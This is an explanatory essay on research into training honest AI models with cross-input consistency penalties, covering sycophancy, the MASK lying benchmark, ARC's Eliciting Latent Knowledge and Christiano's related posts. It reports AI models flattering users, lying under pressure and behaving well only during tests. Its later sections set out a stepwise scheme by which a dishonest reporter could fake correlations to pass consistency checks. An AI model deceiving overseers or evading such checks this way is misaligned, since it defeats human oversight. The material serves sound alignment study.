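# Penalising inconsistency across inputs as a way to train honest AI models

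## What is a penalty on inconsistency across inputs, and why might it produce honesty?

A cross-input consistency penalty is a term in an AI model's training objective that increases when the model's answers to two or more related inputs are inconsistent with each other. Several research groups have proposed such penalties as a way to make models honest, meaning that a model says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. The penalty is practical because it doesn't need a list of correct answers. A person who cannot tell which of two answers is right can often still tell that they cannot both be right. The proposals range from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, to experiments on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) in 2025 and 2026.

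Suppose two people ask a chatbot about monosodium glutamate (MSG), a common flavour enhancer. One asks it to confirm that MSG is safe and just adds flavour, and the chatbot agrees that it is totally safe. The other writes that MSG is harmful, and the chatbot agrees with that too, adding that one should not eat too much of it. Someone who graded either reply alone would find little to object to, since MSG in normal amounts is safe and advice against eating too much of it does no harm. Only a comparison of the two replies shows that the chatbot took its view from the user, a fault usually called sycophancy. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this pair of conversations to argue that developers should train models on groups of related questions.

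### From single answers to a joint score

Ordinary training does not penalise inconsistency across inputs, because it scores each input separately. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply inputs x with target outputs y and adjust the model's parameters θ to raise the sum of log p(y | x), the log-probability that the model gives to each target. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and a reward function grades each one separately. If the graders like agreement, the chatbot gets a high reward for agreeing with each MSG user. Pres and colleagues concede that a large enough model with broad enough data might become consistent anyway, but they doubt that more data will achieve this, since developers have used up most of the easily available text and sycophancy persists.

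Their alternative is a function φ that takes several inputs and the model's answers to all of them, and returns a higher value when the answers fit. In the simplest version φ is 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. Training then looks for the parameters that maximise

L(θ) + λ · E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

Here L is an ordinary training objective of the kind just described, E is the average over answers the model samples, and λ sets how heavily consistency is weighted relative to everything else. Training maximises the whole expression, so the penalty is −φ.

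Suppose the chatbot tells the first user "safe" with probability 0.9 and the second user "safe" with probability 0.1. Two independently sampled replies clash with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the average φ is −0.82. The clash rate falls to 0.18 if training either raises the second probability to 0.9 or lowers the first to 0.1. φ therefore gives the same score to a chatbot that tells everyone MSG is safe and one that tells everyone it is harmful. A chatbot that says "safe" half the time to both users treats them alike, but its replies still clash half the time, for an average φ of −0.5, so this form of φ rewards confident answers as well as equal treatment.

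Developers can optimise the expression by reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward. They can also impose φ as a hard constraint, but gradient-based training handles such constraints badly, so in practice developers enforce them by discarding inconsistent answers when the model is in use. According to Pres and colleagues, the most common method is a single round of self-training, in which developers sample answers from the model, keep the sets that satisfy φ, and fine-tune the model on those sets.

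### What counts as fitting together

Most choices of φ have the same form. Let R be a relation between inputs and S a relation between outputs. Then φ is 0 if R implies S and −1 otherwise. Unrelated questions incur no penalty because R is false for them. In the MSG case, R holds when two messages contain the same question but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the answers have the same meaning. The same form penalises sensitivity to phrasing if the messages differ in wording instead, and bias if they differ in hints about the user's gender or income.

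Other relations require the answers to differ. Pres and colleagues describe a model that has learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should therefore reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. (The learned "fact" is false, as Japan has had four emperors since Meiji, but the penalty works just as well with it as with a true one.) Their formula penalises a model unless it gives opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other. But "Canberra is in Fiji" and "Canberra is in Peru" contradict each other and are both false, so the formula, read literally, penalises a model for rejecting both. This problem does not arise with a statement and its exact negation, because one of the two must be true.

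When the model gives probabilities, the requirement becomes numerical. If it gives 0.7 to "MSG is safe" and 0.6 to "MSG is not safe", the total exceeds 1 by 0.3, and the penalty might be the square of that excess, 0.09. Pres and colleagues also apply φ to calibration. The model states how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then answers it many times, and φ compares the stated probability with the share of correct answers. As they note, this version requires knowing which answers were correct, so it loses the method's main attraction.

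Finally, φ can relate a model's descriptions of itself to its behaviour. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If a factor is decisive according to that reasoning, a tester can change it and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. This relation is the closest of these to honesty, but only to honesty about the model's own workings.

### Consistency, honesty and truthfulness

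*Representation Engineering* (2023) defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. Consistency is a third property, and a model can have any one of the three without the other two.

Consistency, honesty and truthfulness are separate properties. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but tells every user, however they phrase the question, that it is Sydney. That model is consistent but neither honest nor truthful. A second model might believe that the capital is Sydney, that Parliament sits in the capital, and that Parliament sits in Canberra, and report each belief when asked. It is honest, but its answers contradict one another and one of them is false. A third might believe that the capital is Sydney but say "Canberra" to a user who wants to hear that, and "Sydney" to the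 next user. Its first answer is true but dishonest, and its second contradicts it.

Any single answer from the flatterer may be true, but its answers can't all be true if they contradict each other. True statements never contradict each other, so a model that always told the truth would be consistent. The penalty is based on this fact. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, though agreement doesn't prove that any answer is true. The false answer may also come from confusion rather than lying, as with the muddled model.

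Testing whether a model lies requires knowing what it believes, and checking its answers for consistency helps establish this. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that this answer agrees with its answers to related questions. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief. They then put the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement, and count a lie when its statement differs from its belief. Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but score lower on honesty (−0.60), so honesty and truthfulness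 can differ in real systems as well as in invented ones.

A cross-input penalty could make a model's honesty measurable on this test by giving the model settled beliefs where it had none. But training could also change the model's neutral answers to match its lies under pressure. The benchmark would then count fewer lies, even though the model was lying in both cases.

How much a penalty on inconsistency can improve truthfulness depends on why the model makes errors. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesises that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. Made-up answers should vary with the wording of the question, so the penalty can catch them. It can't catch a firmly held false belief, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

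### Why a false story can score perfectly

Suppose a model is asked three questions: (1) Is MSG safe in normal amounts? (2) Can people eat normal amounts of MSG without harm? (3) Is MSG harmful in normal amounts? Questions 1 and 2 should get the same answer, and question 3 the opposite one. In the table, the model gets one penalty point for each pair of definite answers that conflict. The last column adds a trusted answer, "yes", for question 1 only, and the model gets one point if it does not give that answer.

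| Pattern of answers | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Consistency penalty | Loss on trusted Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True throughout | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| False throughout | No | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Never commits | Can't say | Can't say | Can't say | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees with every question | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| One mistake | Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |

The penalty correctly catches the flatterer. But a model that gets everything wrong receives no penalty, nor does one that never commits to an answer, while a model with two right answers out of three receives a penalty of 2. If all three questions had been rewordings of one another, a model that always answers "yes" would also have gone unpenalised. Probabilities have the same problem, because a model that gives 0.5 to every statement satisfies the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one.

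Asking more varied questions reduces the number of false stories that pass the consistency test. For example, a model that inverts every true answer will pass any test built only from statements and their negations, but it fails once the test includes "and". If p is true and q is false, the model denies p but affirms "p and q", which is a contradiction. Adding more logical checks can't rule out every false story, because any complete description of how the world might have been is free of contradiction.

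This is why Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective L next to φ, "to prevent trivial solutions". L may measure how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself. This stops the model from drifting into answering "can't say", but it doesn't correct any consistent false answers that the earlier version already gave. L may instead contain trusted answers. In the table, a single trusted answer is enough to make the true pattern the only one with zero in both columns. With thousands of questions and trusted answers to only the easy ones, the result depends on how the model generalises from the questions people can check to those they can't.

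Consistency regularisation, an older machine learning method, has the same division of labour. It is used in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method penalises the classifier if its prediction for an unlabelled image changes when someone crops or distorts the image, while the labelled examples determine what the predictions mean. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) traces one of the current methods for language models to this tradition, citing 2020 work by Xie and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

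Agreement across inputs also differs from agreement between repeated samples on one input, although researchers call both "self-consistency". Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models* that language models contradict themselves on identical prompts. Correct solutions to problems such as those in mathematics tend to converge on one answer while mistakes scatter, so *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* trains the model to favour the answer that recurs. This would not fix the inconsistency in the MSG example, because a chatbot that answered "yes" to both users a hundred times out of a hundred would already be perfectly consistent on each prompt.

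### Two reasons to expect honesty

If consistency does not imply honesty, a proposal to train honest models by penalising inconsistency needs another reason to expect that training will produce honesty, and the literature contains two.

One reason a consistency penalty might produce honesty is that truthful answers may take the least computation to keep consistent. The Alignment Research Center's report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, discusses models that have information their overseers cannot check. It considers how training could favour a component that reports this information over a "human simulator", which reports what a human observer would believe and achieves the same loss. A consistency penalty might help. The model already has an account of the world, which it uses to make predictions, and it can read honest answers off that account. Keeping false answers consistent takes extra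 computation to work out what they imply for each new question. The number of possible clashes also grows quickly, since 20 questions make 190 pairs and 1,000 questions make 499,500. If training favours solutions that take less computation, a rich enough set of questions should favour the truth. Pres and colleagues make a milder claim of this kind, that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more inputs.

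The weak step in this argument is the claim that a model needs extra machinery to give consistent false answers. A model trained on human writing has already learned some false stories along with the facts. The belief that MSG is dangerous, for example, has circulated for decades with supporting details. Repeating it consistently may take very little more computation than repeating the truth.

The other reason applies to a narrower problem and depends on weaker assumptions. If an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion, changes the answer a model would otherwise have given, then training that removes the cue's influence should leave the model's own view. Africa and Mani describe two such methods, which both start from a pair of prompts. For example, a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and a second prompt adds the user's suggestion of a wrong answer, 14. In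 bias-augmented consistency training, the model answers the clean prompt, and developers fine-tune it to give the same response to the prompt with the suggestion. Activation consistency training instead trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads the prompt, to match those from the clean prompt.

Both methods hold the clean side fixed. This removes the ambiguity in the MSG arithmetic above, where either answer could change to match the other, but the result then depends on the clean answer being honest and correct. If the model lies or makes a mistake without the cue, the training teaches it to do the same with the cue. Whether the training reduces sycophancy has to be tested, since Africa and Mani found cases where consistency training increased it.

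### Objections to consistency as a goal

The most obvious objection that Pres and colleagues raise to their own position is that φ merely moves the difficulty, because developers must now specify which inputs are related and what the relation requires, instead of specifying good behaviour. They reply that this is the easier task, because judging whether two answers agree is simpler than producing a good answer, and existing language models can both do the judging and write the related questions. That seems right for rewordings of a factual question, but it is less clear elsewhere, as the example of two contradictory statements that are both false suggests. A judge with the same misconceptions as the trained model will also make the same judgements about which statements follow from others.

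A second worry is that the model will learn to give answers too cautious ever to conflict, like the "can't say" row in the table. Pres and colleagues accept this and conclude that nobody should train for consistency alone. They recommend either combining it with the usual objectives, which reward helpful and specific answers, or adding it afterwards with a limit on how far the model may drift. They also accept that consistency may reduce a model's ability where context ought to matter, and say that how much is an open empirical question. They argue that a model which explains its own behaviour reliably would be usable in high-stakes settings even if it were somewhat less accurate. The paper reports no experiment that measures either the loss in ability or the gain in reliability.

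Another reason for doubt is that researchers have often built symmetries and other structure into machine-learning systems by hand, and larger general-purpose systems have then overtaken them. Pres and colleagues reply that φ constrains the model's behaviour and leaves its architecture alone, so the model can still be scaled up in the usual way. This addresses the concern about flexibility, but a larger model trained without φ might still become consistent by itself.

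The most important objections for honesty concern what happens when the training succeeds. If developers derive φ from human judgements, a model can learn to satisfy the judges, and people are easily persuaded by explanations that sound plausible. Pres and colleagues say that consistency of visible behaviour "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", and advise using human feedback sparingly. They also consider that strong pressure for consistency across many contexts might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, including what it tends to do and how people treat it. Such a model could recognise when it is being tested and, if its aims were bad, behave well during tests and pursue those aims elsewhere.

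They reply that a model that describes itself reliably should be easier to oversee, and might simply report an intention to deceive. But here they assume that the training has produced faithful self-descriptions, when the objection was that it might produce descriptions that match the model's behaviour only where somebody checks. They also call for separate tests of deception and of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) in any model trained for consistency.

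Consistency may not always be desirable, even when it is sincere. In *Position*, which shares an author with the first paper, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that departing from each is sometimes justified. They would treat consistency as a norm that recognisable and openly stated reasons can override. Pres and colleagues do not ask for perfect consistency either, and their framework allows answers to vary with preferences that a user has stated explicitly. However, the framework provides no way to judge which differences between two inputs are irrelevant. A user's opinion of MSG is plainly irrelevant to whether it is safe, but it may be most of what matters when the user asks whether to cook with it.

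## How does the Alignment Research Center's 2021 proposal work?

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021. People may be unable to check a powerful AI's account of its own plan the way they can look up a chatbot's answer about MSG. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several training methods for this situation, including a penalty on inconsistency across inputs. They ran no experiments on the penalty. Their proposal consists of an argument, some pseudocode and a worked example with invented numbers.

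### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many actuators, the machinery that can stop a robber. People can watch the camera feed, but they don't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is what ARC calls the predictor. It takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A person can judge the forecast footage even if they can't understand the actions. Developers train another model to imitate these judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose forecast footage this model rates highly.

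However, footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some action sequences keep the diamond in the room, while others let it be stolen and leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Nothing in the search favours one kind over the other. But the predictor must represent the difference somewhere, because it could hardly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft without taking the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting this information out of the predictor.

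ARC proposes attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, people could reject any plan for which it answered "no", even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with cases that people can judge. Developers let a weak AI run the SmartVault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. People answer questions about what happened, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope the reporter will stay honest when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

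ARC examines this hope in a simplified setting where the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where the probabilities of each variable's values depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Their nets have different variables. For example, the predictor might record what occupies each position in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

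A reporter that ARC calls the direct translator would answer questions honestly by converting the predictor's variables into the person's. It would find the diamond's position and check which of the person's categories that position falls under. Another reporter, the human simulator, would take only the footage and the actions from the predictor and work out what a person who saw them would believe.

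In the training cases, people are right about what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, in which case the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training cases, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it copies those mistakes.

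In ARC's research method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation where it fails. A single such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. ARC therefore does not claim that training would produce the human simulator, and a strategy it judges insufficient might still work on many real models.

ARC concluded that better training data alone would not separate the two reporters, and that training would also need some preference for the translator. For instance, the person who planned a theft could label it, since she knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating a person who checks for every trick that people can think of, and that reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

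ARC first considered three penalties on how the reporter arrives at its answers. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator, because the simulator must contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But a larger predictor may need a longer dictionary, which could eventually become more complex than the model of a person. A penalty on computation time seems to help because the translator can reuse the predictor's work in computing what happened. But translation may also become slower as the predictor grows, while the time needed to simulate a person stays much the same unless the training questions require very hard inferences. ARC thought that a clever dataset might overcome this objection. It also considered penalising a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, since the simulator,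 unlike the translator, needs the finished footage. In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first, and then takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. A dishonest reporter can then determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

### Comparing answers across situations

None of these penalties compares the reporter's answers across different situations. The human simulator handles each situation separately and gives the answer that a person would find most convincing there, so nothing keeps its answers consistent with each other. ARC therefore proposed to run the same predictor on many inputs and "penalize inconsistencies across different inputs".

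Suppose two situations have almost the same actions and almost the same footage, but a flaw in the picture reveals the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only where the flaw is visible may be simulating a person. Its answers are suspicious because the reported facts change with what a person could detect, even though neither answer looks wrong by itself. The two answers don't logically contradict each other either, because the camera might really have been working in one situation and not in the other.

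ARC meant the consistency penalty to strengthen the penalty on computation time, since keeping false answers consistent should take extra computation. If developers choose the situations at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which of its other answers it has to match, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. ARC compares this to questioning provers separately in complexity theory, but it also describes how a dishonest reporter might pass the checks with little computation.

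The appendix turns the idea into an algorithm:

1. Developers pick a quantity that they can describe in ordinary language, such as the location of the diamond, and list all the values it can take.
2. They draw some initial footage and a sequence of actions from a dataset. The predictor samples one way that events might unfold, including hidden events such as tampering.
3. They ask the reporter which of the listed values best describes the quantity in that imagined future.
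4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count the answers, which gives a probability distribution over the values.
5. A person scores how implausible it is that a good predictor and an honest reporter would produce this distribution.
6. The developers add the score to the reporter's loss.

The reporter then minimises

loss on questions people can answer + λ · implausibility of the distribution

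where λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in ARC's pseudocode). The person who scores the distribution never has to know what happened in any of the imagined futures. She needs only some idea of how often things happen, or of which things tend to happen together. This differs from the function φ in the general objective, which scores a set of individual answers. An answer that is acceptable in every single case can still be too frequent, or can occur too often alongside another answer.

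It is hard to specify what the person should compare the distribution with. The simplest version in *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses conditional probabilities. People know that objects tend to stay where they are, so if the reporter places a block at some position at one moment, it should usually place it there at the next. People may also have vaguer knowledge, for example that one event makes another more likely. But some human beliefs are false, and a check that enforced them would penalise honest reporters. A check loose enough to tolerate every human error might exclude nothing. ARC left this problem open. It argued that nobody knew how to build a working algorithm even with a perfect check, so the definition of consistency was not the obstacle.

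ARC notes that developers could pick quantities at random, but that it would be more efficient to search for the checks most likely to expose a dishonest reporter.

### The tampering example

A robber intends to steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. In a certain set of situations, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with its own sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

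Some of the action sequences share an innocent-looking property, X. ARC's example is repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and so be a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor accounts for this mechanism and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. A person can notice X but sees no significance in it, so leaves the probability of tampering at 1%. Both the predictor and the person give a successful defence a probability of 1% and treat it as independent of tampering.

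The diamond looks safe if the SmartVault tampers, defends, or does both. Given X, the predictor assigns this a probability of 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.5%, and the person assigns it a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. ARC rounds these figures to 50% and 2%.

The direct translator reads the hidden events from each imagined future. Across many futures with X, it reports tampering in 49% of them, a successful defence in 1%, and both in 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49%.

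The human simulator uses only the footage. In 50.5% of the futures the diamond is visibly gone, and the simulator reports neither tampering nor a defence. In the other 49.5% the diamond looks safe, and the simulator estimates what a person would conclude from that. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally good explanations, so each has a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199 = 50.3%. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 0.503 × 0.495 = 24.9% of all futures with X, and a successful defence also in 24.9%.

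These two groups of futures hardly overlap. If tampering explains the footage, the person has no need to suppose that the SmartVault also stopped the robber. When the diamond looks safe, the person assigns a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50% to both events having happened. Since the diamond looks safe in 49.5% of futures, the simulator reports both events in 0.25% of all futures. ARC gives 0.5% for this overlap, apparently because it multiplied by 50% for the separate events but not for the overlap. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both figures are far below the 6.2% expected if the two events were independent and each had a probability of 24.9%.

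| Reported in futures with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| Successful defence only | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Both, if the two events were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

The correlation between reports of tampering and reports of defence is about −0.32 for the simulator and zero for the translator, so a penalty on negative correlations would favour the translator. A cruder check that only compared each reported frequency with the person's expectations would do worse, because the person expects tampering in 1% of the futures with X, and the translator's 49% is further from that than the simulator's 25%.

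The size of the effect depends on one ratio. Let t and d be the probabilities that the person gives to tampering and to a successful defence. Let h be the person's probability that the diamond looks safe, and a the predictor's, all given X. The simulator reports tampering with frequency at/h, a defence with frequency ad/h, and both with frequency atd/h. Independence would make the overlap (at/h) × (ad/h), so the reported overlap differs from it by a factor of

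(atd/h) / (a²td/h²) = h/a

In the example, h/a is 0.0199 / 0.495 = 0.04, so the simulator reports both events together about 25 times less often than independence would imply. If the predictor's estimate of how often the diamond will look safe matches the person's, the ratio is 1 and the correlation disappears. If the person's estimate is higher, the ratio is above 1 and the correlation is positive. ARC therefore proposes checking whether the person overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond will look safe before deciding which sign of correlation to penalise. Developers can do this with the same algorithm by asking together whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The resulting distribution over 16 combinations of "true" and "false" contains both the correlation and how often the diamond looks safe.

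The check can fail even when the simulator does nothing to evade it. The figures above assume that the simulator chooses between explanations in proportion to the person's probabilities, but ARC's pseudocode has the reporter give the value that *best* describes the quantity. If the person thought a successful defence even slightly more likely than tampering, a simulator that always gave the best explanation would report a defence every time the diamond looked safe. Because it would never report tampering, the check would find no correlation between reports of tampering and anything else.

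The penalty can also count against the honest translator. ARC recognises that tampering and defence might not really be independent, since the SmartVault may have the resources for only one of them. It claims in a footnote that the simulator will still show the larger negative correlation whenever the predictor expects the diamond to look safe more often than the person does, but this isn't always true. Suppose X led to tampering in 49% of futures and to a successful defence in a different 49%, while the person still thought that the two were independent and that each had a 1% chance. The translator would truthfully report that they never occur together. The simulator would report them together in about 0.5% of futures, so its negative correlation would be slightly weaker than the translator's.

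The check also requires many samples, because X can hold in at most about 2% of situations (tampering has a probability of 49% given X but only 1% overall). If the events were independent and occurred at the simulator's reported frequencies, 400 futures with X would contain about 25 overlaps, whereas the simulator would report about one. That difference is easy to see, but the developers would have to sample roughly 20,000 futures to find 400 with X, unless they could sample those futures directly. ARC says more efficient sampling would be necessary. Someone must also notice X first, which ARC concedes might take a lot of work.

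### Christiano's earlier posts

Christiano had been working on the same difficulty in a series of online posts in 2021. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he hoped that a model trained on questions with reliable answers would learn what he called the intended policy of answering honestly to the best of its ability. He feared that it would instead learn to predict what a human would answer, especially if its main task already required it to predict humans.

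Christiano proposed a remedy in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Consistency is central to it, though in a different sense. The AI has one world model and two outputs, or heads. The honest head translates the world model into language, and the other head predicts what a human would say. Christiano measures the simplicity of each part by the length of its description in bits, and assumes that training favours short descriptions. In his example, the world model takes a trillion bits (N), the honest head 10,000 and the human-predicting head 1,000. The human-predicting head is shorter because the world model already contains humans, so the head only has to point to what they would write. A preference for simplicity therefore selects the dishonest model, which takes N + 1,000 bits, over the honest one, which takes N + 10,000.

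To remove this advantage, Christiano builds the model in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how humans answer questions, and takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest on the condition that the two heads agree on a small set of questions that humans answer correctly. Very few possible models of humans would satisfy this condition, because most of them would not use language correctly. If only 1 in 2^10,000 would, the condition replaces 10,000 bits of description, and the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the dishonest model.

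Consistency here means agreement between two answers to the same question, not between answers to different inputs. It is meant to reduce the number of bits needed to describe honesty, not to catch lies. It does this by using the information about language in the honest head to narrow down the model of humans. Christiano says that this can at most remove honesty's disadvantage. To favour honesty, he adds a larger set of questions, including some that ordinary human labellers get wrong and a more careful process corrects. A head that predicts ordinary labellers fails on those questions. A head that predicts the careful process would succeed, but he supposes that it takes 2,000 bits to describe, compared with a net 1,000 for the honest arrangement. He describes the assumptions behind this comparison as "somewhat-heroic".

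A follow-up post from work with Christiano, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found many ways to defeat the scheme. In one of them, a dishonest model replaces the requirement that the heads agree with a requirement that its world model be free of contradictions, which saves bits on describing the world. An honest model could impose both requirements, but the savings might overlap and no longer offset the extra bits that honesty requires. The post then tries a version that checks agreement on all possible inputs, apart from questions that the human could not be expected to understand. The simplest way to satisfy that check may be to fill in a human who understands nothing, so that the check never applies. The post calls this problem "rocks for brains" and treats it as basically fatal to the version.

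*Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes a descendant of the scheme that penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A simulator needs only the footage, so it would still give plausible answers if developers replaced the rest of the predictor, whereas a translator would produce gibberish. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to exposing a fake translator of Chinese by playing a recording in Klingon. A dishonest reporter could evade the penalty by memorising its predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other, which would be easy if the predictor were simple to describe. The penalty also needs checks across inputs. If developers judge only whether each answer fits the footage, the simplest alternative predictor is one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen, and almost any reporter gives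 plausible answers with it. Checks on conditional probabilities rule this predictor out, because it gives nearly every event too low a probability.

The direct forerunner of the cross-input penalty is in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, which ARC's report later superseded. Christiano imagines one case in which a cat is in a room and another in which a hacked camera falsely shows one. An honest mapping from the AI's world model to the human's distinguishes the two cases, while a mapping that relies on the footage gives "there is a cat" for both. Its answers may look reasonable individually, so Christiano considers neighbouring cases. If the hack were slightly less convincing, a person would notice it, and the footage-based mapping would jump from "there is a cat" to "someone has hacked the camera", whereas the honest mapping would not jump.

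He tries to express this as a constraint. Let c be the mapping from a state s′ of the AI's world model to the human's, and let t be a change that people can describe, such as "the camera rotated a little to the left". If f′ applies the change in the AI's world model and f applies it in the human's, an honest mapping should satisfy something like

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Changing the world and then translating it should give the same result as translating it and then making the change. Christiano could not turn this into a working method, because nobody knows how to learn f′, the effect of the change inside the AI's own world model, without using the footage again. The algorithm in ARC's appendix doesn't need f′. It has the predictor generate many situations and looks for patterns in the answers. In a comment under the post, Christiano adds that requiring a model's answers to be conditionally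 independent might rule out the mapping through the footage. In the tampering example, the simulator can be detected this way because its answers make two independent events look dependent.

None of this shows that a model would learn to be honest under such checks. In the comments under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano argues that each new check eliminates some of the bad ways to answer questions. He suggests that eventually only a few isolated ways of answering might remain, and that the result would then depend on whether the truth was the easiest to learn. A sceptical commenter replies that the checks would still allow anything from complete honesty to every degree of coherent inaccuracy. Christiano answers that coherence is difficult, because a model must understand what people mean by their words before it can keep its answers consistent. He thinks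 honesty becomes much more plausible once the answers look coherent however a person investigates them. He also says that nobody had yet really done the experiment, since earlier projects had not asked several questions about the same text and checked whether the answers agreed.

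## Could a dishonest model pass the consistency checks?

Keeping answers coherent may be difficult, as Christiano argued, but a model that managed it could still be lying. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses this as its counterexample to the consistency penalty. Under the penalty, a dishonest reporter must, in ARC's words, "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". ARC asks whether any dishonest strategy can do this, and whether that strategy would take less computation than honesty. If both are true, training that favours solutions that need less computation will favour the dishonest strategy.

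### Whether cheating is possible

ARC suspects that a cheating strategy always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone could determine the truth, but people don't find the truth that way. "The sun will rise tomorrow" and "the sun has always risen until now but won't rise tomorrow" both fit every past observation. People believe the first because they expect simple rules that have worked before to keep working, an expectation that consistency checks can't supply.

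ARC also sketches a way to cheat on the check from the tampering example, which looks for a suspicious correlation between reports of tampering and of a successful defence. A cheating reporter could do the following:

1. It starts as a human simulator and works out what a person would believe about the current input.
2. It searches for three properties, X, Y and Z, such that X holds for this input and simulating a person would make Y and Z strongly correlated whenever X holds. To find out whether the correlation would be positive or negative, it may have to simulate many other inputs and see where people's expectations go wrong.
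3. It changes its beliefs about Y and Z to push the correlation in the opposite direction, while leaving its predictions about the footage as they were.
4. It repeats this for enough triples to save more on the penalty than simulating a person had cost it.

In the tampering example, the plain simulator was detectable because it reported tampering and a successful defence together in only 0.25% of the futures with X. Suppose a cheater instead reports both events in 17% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, and splits the remaining cases equally between tampering alone and a defence alone. Across all futures with X, it then reports each event 28.9% of the time and both together 8.4% of the time, as expected if the events were independent (0.289 × 0.289 = 0.084). This removes the suspicious correlation, and the diamond still looks safe in 49.5% of these futures. But the cheater reports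 a successful defence in 28.9% of them, when the true figure is 1%.

ARC calls its procedure a rough sketch. Carefully rejecting the penalty would require writing out both the checks and the cheating algorithm, then verifying that this algorithm gets a low loss. One gap is that the sketch doesn't show that a reporter could make all the adjustments at once. The same event can appear in many triples, tampering might also correlate with the time of day or the number of robbers, and each adjustment could disturb a correlation that the reporter had already corrected.

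### What cheating costs

Most of this work involves only the human's model of the world, which stays the same size when developers build a larger predictor. Direct translation may take more computation as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor, simulating and adjusting human beliefs would take negligible computation by comparison. The second step is the exception, because the direction in which the reporter has to fake a correlation depends on which way people are wrong. The obvious way to determine that is to run the huge predictor on several inputs with property X.

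*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a way that takes less compute. Suppose an intermediate model is slightly better than the human's model and far smaller than the predictor. When its answer differs from that of the human's model, the human's model is probably wrong, so the reporter can run the intermediate model instead of the predictor. ARC's illustrative sizes are N for the human's Bayes net, 2N for the intermediate model and 10¹² × N for the predictor. If the compute for a run is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths of the compute for one run of the predictor.

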